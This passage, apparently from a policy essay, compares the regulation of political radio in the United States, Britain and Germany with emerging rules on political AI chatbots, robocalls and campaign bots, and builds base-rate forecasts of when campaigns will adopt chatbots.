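The first well-known test of that power to exclude came in January 2024. A political action committee backing Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, paid for a chatbot that imitated him. The start-up Delphi built the bot on OpenAI's technology, and the bot told users it was an AI. OpenAI's rules banned both campaigning and imitating people without their consent, and the company suspended Delphi's account days before the New Hampshire primary. The *Washington Post* reported that the committee had already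 asked Delphi to switch to open models, and that the bot ran on them briefly before Delphi took it down.

After CBS dropped Father Coughlin, he bought time from independent stations. Phillips's supporters had nearly the same option because they needed only another model, although open models were much further behind the best closed ones in 2024 than they are now.

Company rules have since diverged. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibit political campaigning. Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive uses and voter targeting. A texting bot that answers questions about a candidate's record would seem to break OpenAI's rule but might comply with Anthropic's, depending on how the campaign chose the recipients. Dozens of campaigns ran such bots in 2026, so either suppliers are using models with looser rules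 or nobody is enforcing the strict ones.

There is a reasonable case for a strict ban on campaign bots, because a company cannot check thousands of them for false claims and selective enforcement would look partisan. However, a ban hurts long-shot candidates most, since they gain the most from a bot. It also leaves the company as the only political speaker its rules don't restrain.

### Governments and the content of models

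Governments can steer models by pressuring their owners. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be excluded. It does not regulate what companies offer the public. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

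Supporters can point to evidence of slant. On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building progressive, secular views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* leaned left, though this does not prove that anyone intended the lean. A government has good reason not to want a partisan tool drafting its letters. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, adds that Vance overlooked the one owner who had been caught pushing his own politics. A Brookings essay argues that developers cannot remove political bias entirely, and that demanding conservative values in the name of neutrality would not solve the problem.

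The order's disclosure option is better than its naming of a specific dogma, because disclosure would help critics of any party, while the next administration could name a different dogma. The order also gives companies a reason to please whoever is in office. A company that adjusts its model for federal buyers may find it cheaper to sell that version to everyone.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

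The Chinese rules also forbid ethnic discrimination and false information, and they prevent a private owner like Musk from rewriting a chatbot's politics overnight. However, the state takes over the owner's power, and users cannot escape a slant by switching chatbots. If every chatbot in China favoured the Communist Party, the companies would be obeying the law. The Nazis inherited a radio system that earlier governments had centralised, and a new government would inherit central control of chatbots in the same way. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, some of these limits may also affect users abroad, although those users can retrain the models to remove the limits.

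Pressure may also work without a written rule. Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English, according to research that Timoneda cites. Caution about the Russian government may explain the difference, though nobody outside Google can confirm it.

### The four measurements

| Measurement | xAI and Grok |
|---|---|
| Audience at first political use | between 33% and 49% of American adults used any chatbot (February 2025); Grok's share was much smaller |
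| Adoption lag | about five months (February to July 2025) |
| Rule lag | about five months for federal purchases (February to July 2025); no general American rule on what owners tell the public |
| Effect on opinion | unknown |

The dates depend on counting the February 2025 prompt as the first political use, even though xAI blamed it on an employee. If the count started with the prompt changes xAI made openly in July 2025, there would be almost no adoption lag, because the company revised Grok's politics several times that month. Like Coughlin, Musk already had an audience when he turned to politics on his own medium.

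The effect of the new prompt is unknown because everyone on X got it at the same moment, which left no comparison group. xAI could have measured the effect by giving the new prompt to a random half of users, as Velez and colleagues did with their assistant. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on Grok.

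## Rules for political radio and for political AI

No general American law stopped xAI from changing the political slant of Grok's answers overnight. American radio stations once had much the same freedom. Before 1927 a station could give one candidate an hour of airtime and refuse the others, and until 1941 its owner could campaign on the air. Congress and regulators ended these freedoms one at a time, often after a particular dispute.

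### A fight over a wavelength

The law governing early radio dated from 1912, when most transmissions were in Morse code. Operators needed a licence from the secretary of commerce. In 1923 a court ruled that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, had to license anyone who met the law's conditions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. Hoover continued to assign each station's wavelength and hours.

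Zenith, a maker of radio sets, tested Hoover's power to impose conditions on stations. Its station WJAZ could broadcast only from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when General Electric's Denver station was not using the wavelength, according to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*. In December 1925 Zenith moved WJAZ to a wavelength reserved for Canada. The government sued, and in April 1926 a federal court ruled that the 1912 law did not let Hoover impose such conditions. Stations could now choose their own wavelength, power and hours, and many drowned one another out.

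The House had begun work on a new radio bill that March, and the interference made it urgent. Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created the Federal Radio Commission, which could license a station for up to three years if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Only a small part of the Act concerned politics.

### La Follette's complaint and the equal opportunities rule

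On 15 October 1924, the Des Moines station WHO refused airtime to Robert La Follette, the third-party presidential candidate, and he accused monopoly interests of conspiring against him. According to Chester, the station refused him because he had not booked early enough, and the same requirement had kept a Republican senator off the air. Two weeks later, a station in Schenectady, General Electric's home town, broadcast, uncensored, a speech in which La Follette attacked the company.

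His evidence was weak, but Chester counts the charge of discrimination among the reasons Congress adopted an equal-time rule. *A Congressional History of Political Broadcasting Regulations in the United States* (Lau, 1967) lists several similar complaints from others in the same campaign. Representative Emanuel Celler, for example, said that AT&T had asked him for $10 a minute and that he did not know whether his opponents had to pay as much.

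A Senate committee first proposed a much stronger rule than the one Congress passed. It would have treated stations as common carriers, like railways, whenever they broadcast candidates or "any question affecting the public". They would have had to serve all comers without discrimination. Senator Clarence Dill said this clause drew more objections than nearly all the rest of the bill, and replaced it with a rule for candidates only. The final version, Section 18 of the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, had three parts:

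- A station that let one legally qualified candidate use its facilities had to offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office.
- It could not censor what the candidates said.
- It did not have to carry any candidate at all.

Several members of Congress foresaw the problems. Senator Albert Cummins expected stations to refuse all candidates, because accepting one would oblige them to accept the rest. Dill replied that this would be better than letting a station favour one party. Representative Thomas Blanton asked what would happen if a rich candidate could pay a station's $5,000 charge and a poor one could not. A colleague assured him that the commission could prevent discrimination, but in practice the rule gave the poor candidate only the right to buy time on the same terms. The rule would have done little for La Follette, whose supporters got perhaps an eighth to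 a tenth of the Republicans' airtime in 1924, largely because the Republicans had more money.

Senator Robert Howell objected that the rule did not cover candidates' supporters or public questions. Coughlin's attacks on Roosevelt in 1936 proved Howell right, because Coughlin was not a candidate and Section 18 gave Roosevelt no right to reply. The common-carrier clause would have covered Coughlin, but it might also have prevented CBS from dropping him in 1931.

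### Section 315

In 1933 Congress voted to extend the rule to candidates' supporters and ballot questions, and to stop stations charging politicians more than ordinary advertisers. Hoover, by then president, let the bill die unsigned on his last day in office. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the 1927 rule as Section 315.

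Cummins was partly right about its effects. If six people are running for governor and a station gives one of them a free half hour, the other five can each demand the same, so the station could have to give away three hours in all. Lau found that stations therefore gave away little time, and that the main parties had to buy most of theirs. Smaller parties could rarely afford airtime.

Nobody had settled whether the rule covered news. In 1926 Senator Simeon Fess had asked whether a candidate who spoke at a public celebration would trigger it, and Dill had left the question to the future commission. In February 1959, after a complaint from Lar Daly, a fringe candidate for mayor of Chicago, the FCC ruled that even routine appearances on news programmes counted. Robert Sarnoff, the president of NBC, warned of "a major curtailment" of political coverage, and within months Congress exempted newscasts,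 news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events. Vos and Ashley (2014) argue in *Amending Equal Time* that the exemptions helped push political groups towards paid advertising.

Section 315 is still law, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal Time Rule* points out, and people often confuse it with the Fairness Doctrine, which is no longer law. Section 315 applies to licensed broadcasters, so it gives a candidate no rights against a chatbot company.

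### Britain's ban on controversy

Britain controlled political radio earlier than the United States did, though at first without a written rule. The Post Office licensed a single broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company. Its licence of January 1923 did not forbid controversy, according to Hollins's *The Presentation of Politics* (1981). That year, the Post Office's solicitor told an official committee that he did not think the government could have stopped a politician's broadcast speech. But the postmaster general had just complained about a talk on a building strike, and John Reith, who ran the company, told the committee that the company would "be inclined to interpret influence as instruction". Reith had good reason to be cautious, because the company needed the government to renew its licence.

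The parties made their first election broadcasts in 1924 (Cross and Wring, 2019, *The longest running series on television*). In July 1926 the playwright George Bernard Shaw refused to promise that a speech for his seventieth birthday would avoid controversy, and the BBC did not broadcast it.

At the start of 1927 a public corporation replaced the company, and the government made its restrictions explicit. The new BBC could not express its own opinions on public policy or broadcast anything on political, religious or industrial controversy. Winston Churchill called the ban "absolutely idiotic", according to *British Broadcasts* (1928) in the Hawera Star, a New Zealand paper. On 5 March 1928 the prime minister told Parliament that the BBC could broadcast controversy as an experiment but still could not express its own opinions (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1928). The government followed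 a committee's advice that the BBC's governors allow "a moderate amount" of controversy and treat all sides with "scrupulous fairness".

The British government wrote its radio rules and then relaxed them before 1933, while fewer than half of families had a licensed set. Britain has also kept its ban on paid electoral advertising, which now applies mainly to television and radio. Someone like Coughlin could not have bought airtime on a chain of British stations, but a candidate like La Follette would have had only the BBC to ask. The system depended on restraint by both the BBC and ministers. American law gave politicians more ways to get on the air if they could pay.

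### Station owners and the Fairness Doctrine

The United States also barred station owners from advocacy on air, fourteen years after Britain. The Mayflower company had applied to take over the frequency of WAAB in Boston, which had broadcast editorials in favour of particular candidates. The FCC let WAAB keep its licence because it had stopped the editorials, but ruled in 1941 that a station could not be an advocate.

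In 1949 the commission lifted this ban and adopted the Fairness Doctrine. Owners could take sides again, but they had to give time to controversial public issues and air opposing views. The doctrine did not require equal time, so a station that ran an hourly commentary against a new dam could meet its duty with a few interviews with the dam's supporters. It filled the gap Howell had complained of, since it covered issues as well as candidates. The broadcasters' voluntary code of 1939 had addressed the same gap by banning the sale of time for controversy, but the trade association dropped that rule in 1945.

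The legal case for regulating stations was that frequencies were scarce. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld FCC rules on the networks partly because not everyone could broadcast. This argument weakened as the number of AM stations grew from 1,867 in 1949 to 3,539 in 1961, when there were also 815 FM stations. In 1987 the FCC repealed the fairness doctrine, arguing that the public had plenty of other sources and that the rule discouraged stations from covering controversy.

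### Partisan radio under the doctrine and after it

Conservative radio had grown large while the Fairness Doctrine was in force, although many people blame the doctrine's repeal for partisan talk radio. The historian Paul Matzko, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that more than 400 stations carried the preacher Carl McIntire by 1964. McIntire had an estimated 20 million listeners, about as many as Rush Limbaugh had a generation later. Two other conservative hosts, Clarence Manion and Billy James Hargis, were each on more than 100 stations.

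Matzko and two economists compared counties near a station that had recently added one of the three hosts with counties that had no such station nearby. Within two congressional elections, the Republican vote rose by 3% more in the first group, though part of the difference later faded. This evidence is weaker than Wang's on Coughlin because stations chose which programmes to carry, and an owner in a county already turning Republican had more reason to add McIntire. Matzko partly blames a government censorship campaign for the programmes' later decline. If he is right, the doctrine was easy to ignore until officials chose to enforce it, and then they could use it against their critics.

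*From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025) studies the period after the repeal, using Salem Communications, a Christian broadcaster that grew from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 in 2005. It uses Wang's method of comparing real signals with those predicted for flat ground. Between 1992 and 1996, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about 0.8 percentage points, a third of Coughlin's effect. The gain was larger in counties with many evangelical Protestants and lasted for at least five elections. The paper estimates a persuasion rate of about 3%, compared with 28% for Coughlin.

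Salem announced its move from purely religious programmes to conservative political talk only in 1995, so listeners had little more than a year of it before the 1996 election. Either the talk worked quickly, or the estimate also includes the effect of sermons or of some other change in the counties Salem reached. McRae found no sign that those counties were moving towards the Republicans before Salem arrived.

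McRae credits Salem's growth to the 1987 repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but the study compares counties, not legal regimes, so it cannot separate their effects. The 1996 Act probably mattered more for Salem's size. Until then no company could own more than about 40 stations, so a chain of 100 would have been illegal with or without the Fairness Doctrine. The repeal may have mattered more for what the stations broadcast, because Salem no longer had to find opponents to answer its hosts.

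### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats in the state got a call in a voice like President Biden's. The call used his phrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, according to prosecutors, suggested that voting in the primary would stop people voting in November. On 8 February, the FCC (2024) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that already restricted automated calls.

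The commission could move fast because it did not need a new law. It had also opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls in November 2023, two months before the Biden calls, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Its announcement described AI voices in robocalls as illegal, but the ruling only applies the old restrictions to them, so a campaign can still use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to it. The campaign needs their consent even when a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), so it cannot avoid the rule by having a volunteer choose the words.

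The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID, rather than under the agency's new ruling. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The case was about as clear as political deception with AI gets, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, according to Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*. In a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal court later ordered him to pay damages to voters who had received the calls.

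The ruling on voices does not cover text-only bots, which may be one reason campaigns in 2026 mostly sent texts. In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls and texts, but proposed rules are not binding until the commission adopts them.

### Disclosure in a few states

No federal law governs AI in elections, Bode and Groome reported in November 2026. At a meeting they describe, the political scientist Lia Merivaki advised states and local governments to make their own rules. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that people are talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). In July 2026, New Jersey was considering a similar rule for campaigns that use generative AI to give voters election information.

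California's requirement appears to come from a 2018 law written with automated social media accounts in mind. The law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. North Dakota's governor signed the state's rule in 2025.

These duties resemble Section 19 of the 1927 Radio Act, which required stations to announce who had paid for a programme. Both require telling the audience who or what is addressing them, without restricting the message. Disclosure stops people from mistaking a bot for a volunteer, but it probably will not stop the bot from persuading them. In the election experiments by Lin's team, people shifted their views even though they knew an AI would try to change their minds.

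### Europe and Brazil

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires labels that identify who paid for an advertisement and which election it concerns. It allows online advertisers to use personal data to target voters only with those voters' explicit consent. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, much as Cummins had expected radio stations to respond to the equal opportunities rule. The withdrawal spared voters some manipulation, but small parties lost a cheap way of reaching them.

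The EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk" any AI system whose intended purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. Such systems remain legal, but their makers must assess the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvasser's route. A bot that texts voters to win their support would be high-risk, while ChatGPT would not, because OpenAI does not offer it for that purpose. If a campaign turned ChatGPT into a vote-winning bot, the legal duties would fall mainly on the campaign or its supplier.

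The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A simpler duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was also due to start in August 2026.

Brazil acted earlier and went further. Its Superior Electoral Court, which writes binding campaign rules and judges disputes, adopted rules on AI in February 2024. Campaigns must label AI-generated material. They may use chatbots to communicate with voters, but may not present them as the candidate or any other real person. The court also banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even when the person imitated has agreed. Candidates who use them can lose the right to run or, if elected, their office. Takahiro Anno's avatar in Tokyo would probably have been illegal under these rules.

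That is a real loss, since the avatar deceived nobody and let an unknown candidate answer voters. A court that has to settle thousands of cases in a few weeks may still prefer a ban to judging each imitation. The court reportedly also barred AI providers from recommending candidates in the 2026 election, even when users ask. That would be an unusually direct restriction on what a general chatbot can tell a user in private.

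### What each rule reaches

| Rule | Synthetic voice | Paid advertisement | Private conversation | Owner's changes to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling (U.S.) | Automated calls without consent | No | Only by phone, by voice | No |
| State disclosure duties (U.S.) | Not the main target | No | Campaign bot must identify itself | No |
| EU advertising regulation | Only within an advertisement | Label, limits on targeting | Possibly, if a campaign runs the bot | Unclear |
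| EU AI Act | Label on deepfakes | Label on deepfakes | Duties for systems meant to influence votes | Rarely |
| Brazil's court rules | Ban on campaign deepfakes | Label on AI material | Label, and no posing as a real person | Reportedly, no recommending candidates |

The rules are strictest on imitation, which voters can recognise as a wrong and a court can check against a recording. They are weakest in the last column of the table. An American version of Section 18 for AI companies could require a firm that lets one campaign build a bot to offer its rivals the same terms. This would have helped Dean Phillips's supporters only if OpenAI had accepted other campaigns, and OpenAI could still have refused them all. It would not have covered Grok, because xAI changed its own product and sold nothing to a candidate.

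The closer precedent for Grok is the 1941 ban on station editorials, but the FCC could impose that ban because every station needed a federal licence to use a scarce frequency. American chatbot companies don't need a licence, and users can switch to another chatbot. Courts would probably treat a ban on slanted answers as a restriction on speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, and a ban on deepfakes is easier to defend than a ban on slant. A duty to publish system prompts, like the disclosure option for federal suppliers, would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

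### How long the rules took

The table measures time from the first political use of the kind each rule covers. For AI, the starting point is December 2023, when Shamaine Daniels's campaign was using its AI caller.

| Rule | First political use | Rule in force | Rule lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. radio, candidates | November 1921 | February 1927 | 5 years 3 months |
| U.S. radio, owners' opinions | October 1924 | 1941 | about 16 years |
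| U.S. radio, other speakers on public issues | January 1930 | 1949 | about 19 years |
| British radio | October 1924 | January 1927 | 2 years 3 months |
| U.S. AI voices in calls | December 2023 | February 2024 | 2 months |
| Brazil's AI rules | December 2023 | February 2024 | under 3 months |
| EU political advertising | December 2023 | October 2025 | 1 year 10 months |
| EU high-risk AI duties | December 2023 | August 2026, or December 2027 if postponed | 2 years 8 months, or 4 years |
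| U.S. federal election law on AI | December 2023 | none | 3 years so far |

The lag for American owners starts with the Republicans' own station in 1924, and the lag for other speakers with Coughlin's first political broadcast. The table leaves out California because its bot law took effect in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, which makes its lag negative. The EU's advertising regulation covers much more than AI, so its lag is weak evidence of how fast Europe reacted to chatbots.

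Rules came fastest where an official body already had the power to make them. The FCC could use a 1991 law and Brazil's court could write its own rules, so both acted within three months. Congress took more than five years to act on radio. It passed the equal opportunities rule as part of a law it needed to stop stations from drowning one another out, so candidates might have waited longer if Zenith had accepted its limit of two hours of airtime a week.

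## How fast and how far: base rates from the cases

American candidates waited more than five years for a binding rule on political radio, while a binding rule on AI voices in phone calls came within two months. The cases differ just as much on the other three measurements.

| Case | Audience at first political use | Adoption lag | Rule lag | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American parties, radio | about 9% of homes | 4 years | 5 years 3 months | unknown |
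| American presidents, radio | under 1% of homes | about 2 years | 5 years 3 months | unknown |
| Coughlin | about 40% of homes | under 1 year | about 19 years | persuasion rate 28% |
| Brinkley | over 40% of homes | none | 5 years 3 months | unknown |
| Weimar governments and parties | about 0.1% of homes | about 5 years | about 2½ years | persuasion rate 36.8% |
| Nazis | about 24% of homes | about 8 months | about 2½ years | persuasion rate 9.8% |
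| American campaign bots | up to a third of adults | 3 years so far | 2 months, for AI voices in calls | unknown outside experiments |
| xAI and Grok | 33 to 49% of adults, for all chatbots | about 5 months | no general rule yet | unknown |

Coughlin's rule lag ends with the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, nine years after he left the air.

### Base rates from the table

Political actors took up radio before it had a large audience. Three of the six cases began when fewer than one home in ten had a set. The median share of homes with a set was about 17%, the midpoint between 9% and 24%.

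The adoption lags for radio were zero, eight months, under a year, two years, four years and five years. The median is about a year and a half, but no case is close to it. Presidents, Coughlin, Brinkley and the Nazis took two years or less, because each already had listeners or could use airtime that others had to pay for. Grok's five-month lag fits this fast group. The American parties and the Weimar governments took four or five years. Campaign bots belong with this slow group, since a campaign has to find its audience again at each election. If they are not routine by December 2028, they will have taken longer than any of the radio cases.

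For rules on candidates and parties, radio's lags were two years three months in Britain, about two and a half years in Germany and over five years in the United States, so the median was about two and a half years. The AI rules took two months (the FCC), under three months (Brazil), one year ten months (the EU's advertising regulation) and at least two years eight months (the EU's high-risk duties). After three years, Congress has still not passed a law on AI in elections. The median of these five cases is one year ten months and will stay there however long Congress takes. Lawmakers have therefore been somewhat faster with AI than with radio, but the difference is much smaller than it would be if the FCC's two months were typical.

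The only precedent for rules on a private owner's own opinions is the American ban of 1941, which came about 16 years after the first political use. Counting 16 years from Grok's first known political prompt gives 2041. One case cannot support a forecast that precise, but it is a reason not to expect such a rule soon.

Studies of radio give four persuasion rates: about 3% for Salem's Christian stations, 9.8% for the Nazis, 28% for Coughlin and 36.8% for the Weimar government. The median is about 19%, close to the 21% or more that Velez and colleagues found for one overt conversation with a chatbot. What separates the two media is how many people they reach. About 30% of adults outside the South listened regularly to Coughlin, while perhaps 1% of the people a campaign texts hold a long conversation with its bot. If half the people reached are not already convinced, the same persuasion rate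 gives very different results:

- radio: 0.19 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 2.9 percentage points
- texting bot: 0.19 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points

The 1% is generous, because the Wisconsin campaign probably managed about a tenth of that.

### Three clocks for campaign chatbots

The parties first campaigned by radio in 1924 and used it routinely by 1928. It is less clear when radio became their main channel, but both parties planned to make it so in 1932, and in August 1936 *Broadcasting* predicted that it would "carry the brunt" of the campaign. Radio therefore took eight to twelve years, or two to three further presidential elections, to become the parties' main channel.

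A forecaster can apply these dates to chatbots by counting years, elections or audience size. The year count starts in December 2023, with Shamaine Daniels's AI caller, and the election count starts with 2024.

| Clock | Radio became routine | Radio became the main channel | Chatbots routine | Chatbots the main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since first use | after 4 | after 8 to 12 | December 2027 | 2031 to 2035 |
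| Presidential elections since first use | at the next one | at the second or third | 2028 | 2032 or 2036 |
| Audience | at about 25% of homes | at 55 to 78% of homes | by 2024 | about 2027, or never |

Predicting political adoption from audience size has already failed once. A quarter of adults used chatbots by 2024, but in late October 2026 CBS News was still describing campaigns as experimenting with AI texting. The prediction probably failed because texting bots can reach people who have never used a chatbot.

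The audience clock's date for the main channel depends on which radio year we compare against. At the recent rate of growth, chatbot use would pass radio's 1932 level, 55% of adults, in 2027. It might never reach radio's 1936 level of 78%, because only about 60% of adults either use chatbots or think they are at all likely to start soon.

Counting by years and counting by presidential elections both point to 2028, but their agreement adds little evidence. The parties learned radio in presidential campaigns four years apart, so we can't tell from the record whether they needed four years or one more election. The midterms might have separated the two explanations, because bots should have become routine in 2026 if any national election teaches campaigns as much as a presidential one. They very probably did not, even counting lesser-known suppliers such as Akillion, whose chief executive told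 NPR that many of its clients were running for office.

Counting from the medium's launch gives a later date, November 2030, because radio became routine eight years after KDKA's first broadcast and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The range for routine use is therefore 2028 to 2030, and 2028 is the better guess because campaigns spend most in presidential years.

### How little six cases can support

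The chance that campaigns will meet the 2028 date is harder to estimate. All six radio actors made the medium routine within about five years of first using it, but six out of six does not mean that the next actor is certain to do the same. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, allows for this:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

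Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of success as if the record held one extra success and one extra failure. With no cases, the estimate is 1/2, and with one success in one case, it is 2/3. The two imaginary cases matter less as real cases are added.

Based on the six radio cases, the estimated probability that American campaigns will use chatbots routinely by the 2028 election, within five years of first trying them, is (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 88%. This counts the Weimar governments as a success, though strictly they took slightly over five years, from May 1924 to the referendum campaign of 1929. Counting them as a failure lowers the estimate to (5 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 75%. Using only the American parties, the closest match to today's campaigns, gives 67%.

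Even these figures are too confident, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent. The radio cases all come from the 1920s and 1930s and share many causes. Networks and cheaper sets helped every American speaker at about the same time. The Depression gave Coughlin, Brinkley and the Nazis angry audiences, so their successes may be a single test of the effect of hard times rather than three tests of radio. The Republicans and Democrats also watched and copied each other. If the six cases are worth only two independent ones, the estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75%. Under the rule's assumptions, two successes in two cases leave a 5% chance that the true rate is below 37%, while six in six leave a 5% chance that it is below 65%.

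The table also leaves out people who tried radio and gave up, such as demagogues who are now forgotten. For that reason, and because so few campaigns used bots in 2026, about 60% seems a fairer starting estimate than 75% for routine use by 2028.

### Forecasts about political radio

People who lived through radio's early years also made forecasts. Chester collected dozens and checked them against events up to the 1960s. The table lists six.

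| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| John Davis, Democratic candidate, 1924: radio will make long speeches impossible or inadvisable | Half-hour speeches were still normal in 1936; short ones took over in the age of television |
| Robert La Follette, third-party candidate, 1924: radio will reduce misrepresentation in the newspapers | Partly right: listeners could hear candidates for themselves, but nobody corrected the candidates |
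| *The Nation* magazine, 1924: radio will never again matter so much in a campaign | The two parties' radio spending rose about eightfold by 1936 |
| Omaha *World-Herald*, 1928: a month of radio will do the work of six months of campaigning | Campaigns did not become shorter |
| Senator Gerald Nye, 1929: campaigns will run mainly on radio, and touring will largely end | Right about radio, wrong about touring |
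| *Forum* magazine, 1929: only logic will move radio listeners, because no crowd surrounds them | Coughlin moved millions by emotion |

Davis correctly predicted the direction of the change but was off by a couple of decades. The change had started before television, since the Republicans were buying one-minute announcements by 1944. Davis also thought that almost anyone who spoke slowly and did not shout had a good radio voice, which Hoover and Landon disproved.

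La Follette had good reason to distrust newspapers, and Roosevelt later used radio to get around hostile editors, much as La Follette had hoped. But a newspaper reporter could at least print a correction beside a false statement, while radio listeners heard only the speaker.

Nye was so sure of radio's future that he wanted Congress to set up a station in Washington where any politician could speak for free. One station could not have covered the country, and a network would have cost too much. Candidates also kept touring. Harry Truman crossed the country by train in 1948 and beat Thomas Dewey, a much better radio speaker.

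Most of the failed forecasts held that radio would remove something from politics, such as long speeches, touring, emotion or months of campaigning. Forecasts that it would add something did better. In 1924 the writer Eunice Fuller Barnard expected microphones to carry a candidate's personality, down to the creaking of his shirt studs, and Chester judges that most media analysts would agree. The journalist Samuel Blythe correctly expected in 1928 that radio would expand politics without revolutionising it. Chester also found that promoters of television later made nearly all the same claims.

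The cases suggest that campaigns are more likely to add chatbots to their existing methods than to replace canvassers or television advertisements with them. The developer of Daniels's AI caller expected the technology to matter in 2024, and so made the same mistake about timing as Davis.

### Fears of all-powerful persuasion

In the 1930s many people feared that radio could make an audience believe anything. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call this the magic-bullet view, in which propaganda affects every listener equally. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues studied how campaigns work during the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed the same 600 people every month from May to November. To check whether repeated interviews changed people's answers, they also interviewed three similar groups of 600 once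 each during the campaign, and found little difference.

More than half of the voters had chosen a side by May, before either party had a candidate. The campaign led about 14% to a decision that matched their background, and only about 8% switched from one party to the other. Religion, income and whether a person lived in town or country predicted votes well. Of those whose traits strongly favored the Democrats, 83% voted Democratic, and of those whose traits strongly favored the Republicans, 74% voted Republican.

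The study refuted the magic bullet theory, but it did not show that radio was weak. Everyone in the county lived with the same broadcasts, so the study had no comparison group without radio. Both parties also broadcast, so their effects may have cancelled out. People who had made up their minds by May 1940 had already heard seven years of Roosevelt's fireside chats. The 8% of voters who switched sides were also not a small group, since the gap between the candidates would have moved by 16 points if they had all switched in the same direction. Wang estimates that Coughlin's attacks turned about 28% of the listeners who would otherwise have backed Roosevelt, an effect that falls between the two views.

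The alarm over AI in the 2024 elections followed a similar course. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, collects the warnings, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In one survey, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. The essay concludes that the predicted effects did not occur, and that older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more. Its writers had published their doubts in 2023, so they deserve credit for a forecast.

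They mainly argue that mass persuasion is hard for anyone. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on American general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. For a race between a Democrat and a Republican, these results are probably a better base rate than radio's 19%, because they come from modern campaigns in which most voters have already chosen a party.

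The 2024 elections were a poor test of chatbots, however, because hardly any campaign used one to persuade. According to a report by the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs, which the essay cites, most campaign teams used AI only for tasks such as drafting emails and managing events. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date, since newer models have been more persuasive than campaign advertisements in tests. Its argument that campaigns struggle to reach people at all has held up better.

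### How well analogies predict

Forecasting from analogies has been tested, though apparently not for predicting one medium's history from another's. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts predicted what would happen without further instructions. Others first listed similar past cases, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and said which outcome it implied. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome implied by the highest-rated case as the forecast.

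| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule based on those analogies. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

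Even the best group was wrong four times in ten, and the sample was only eight conflicts. Experts who recalled several analogies may have forecast better because they knew more, not because the analogies helped. Predicting how a dispute ends also differs from predicting how many years a technology takes to spread.

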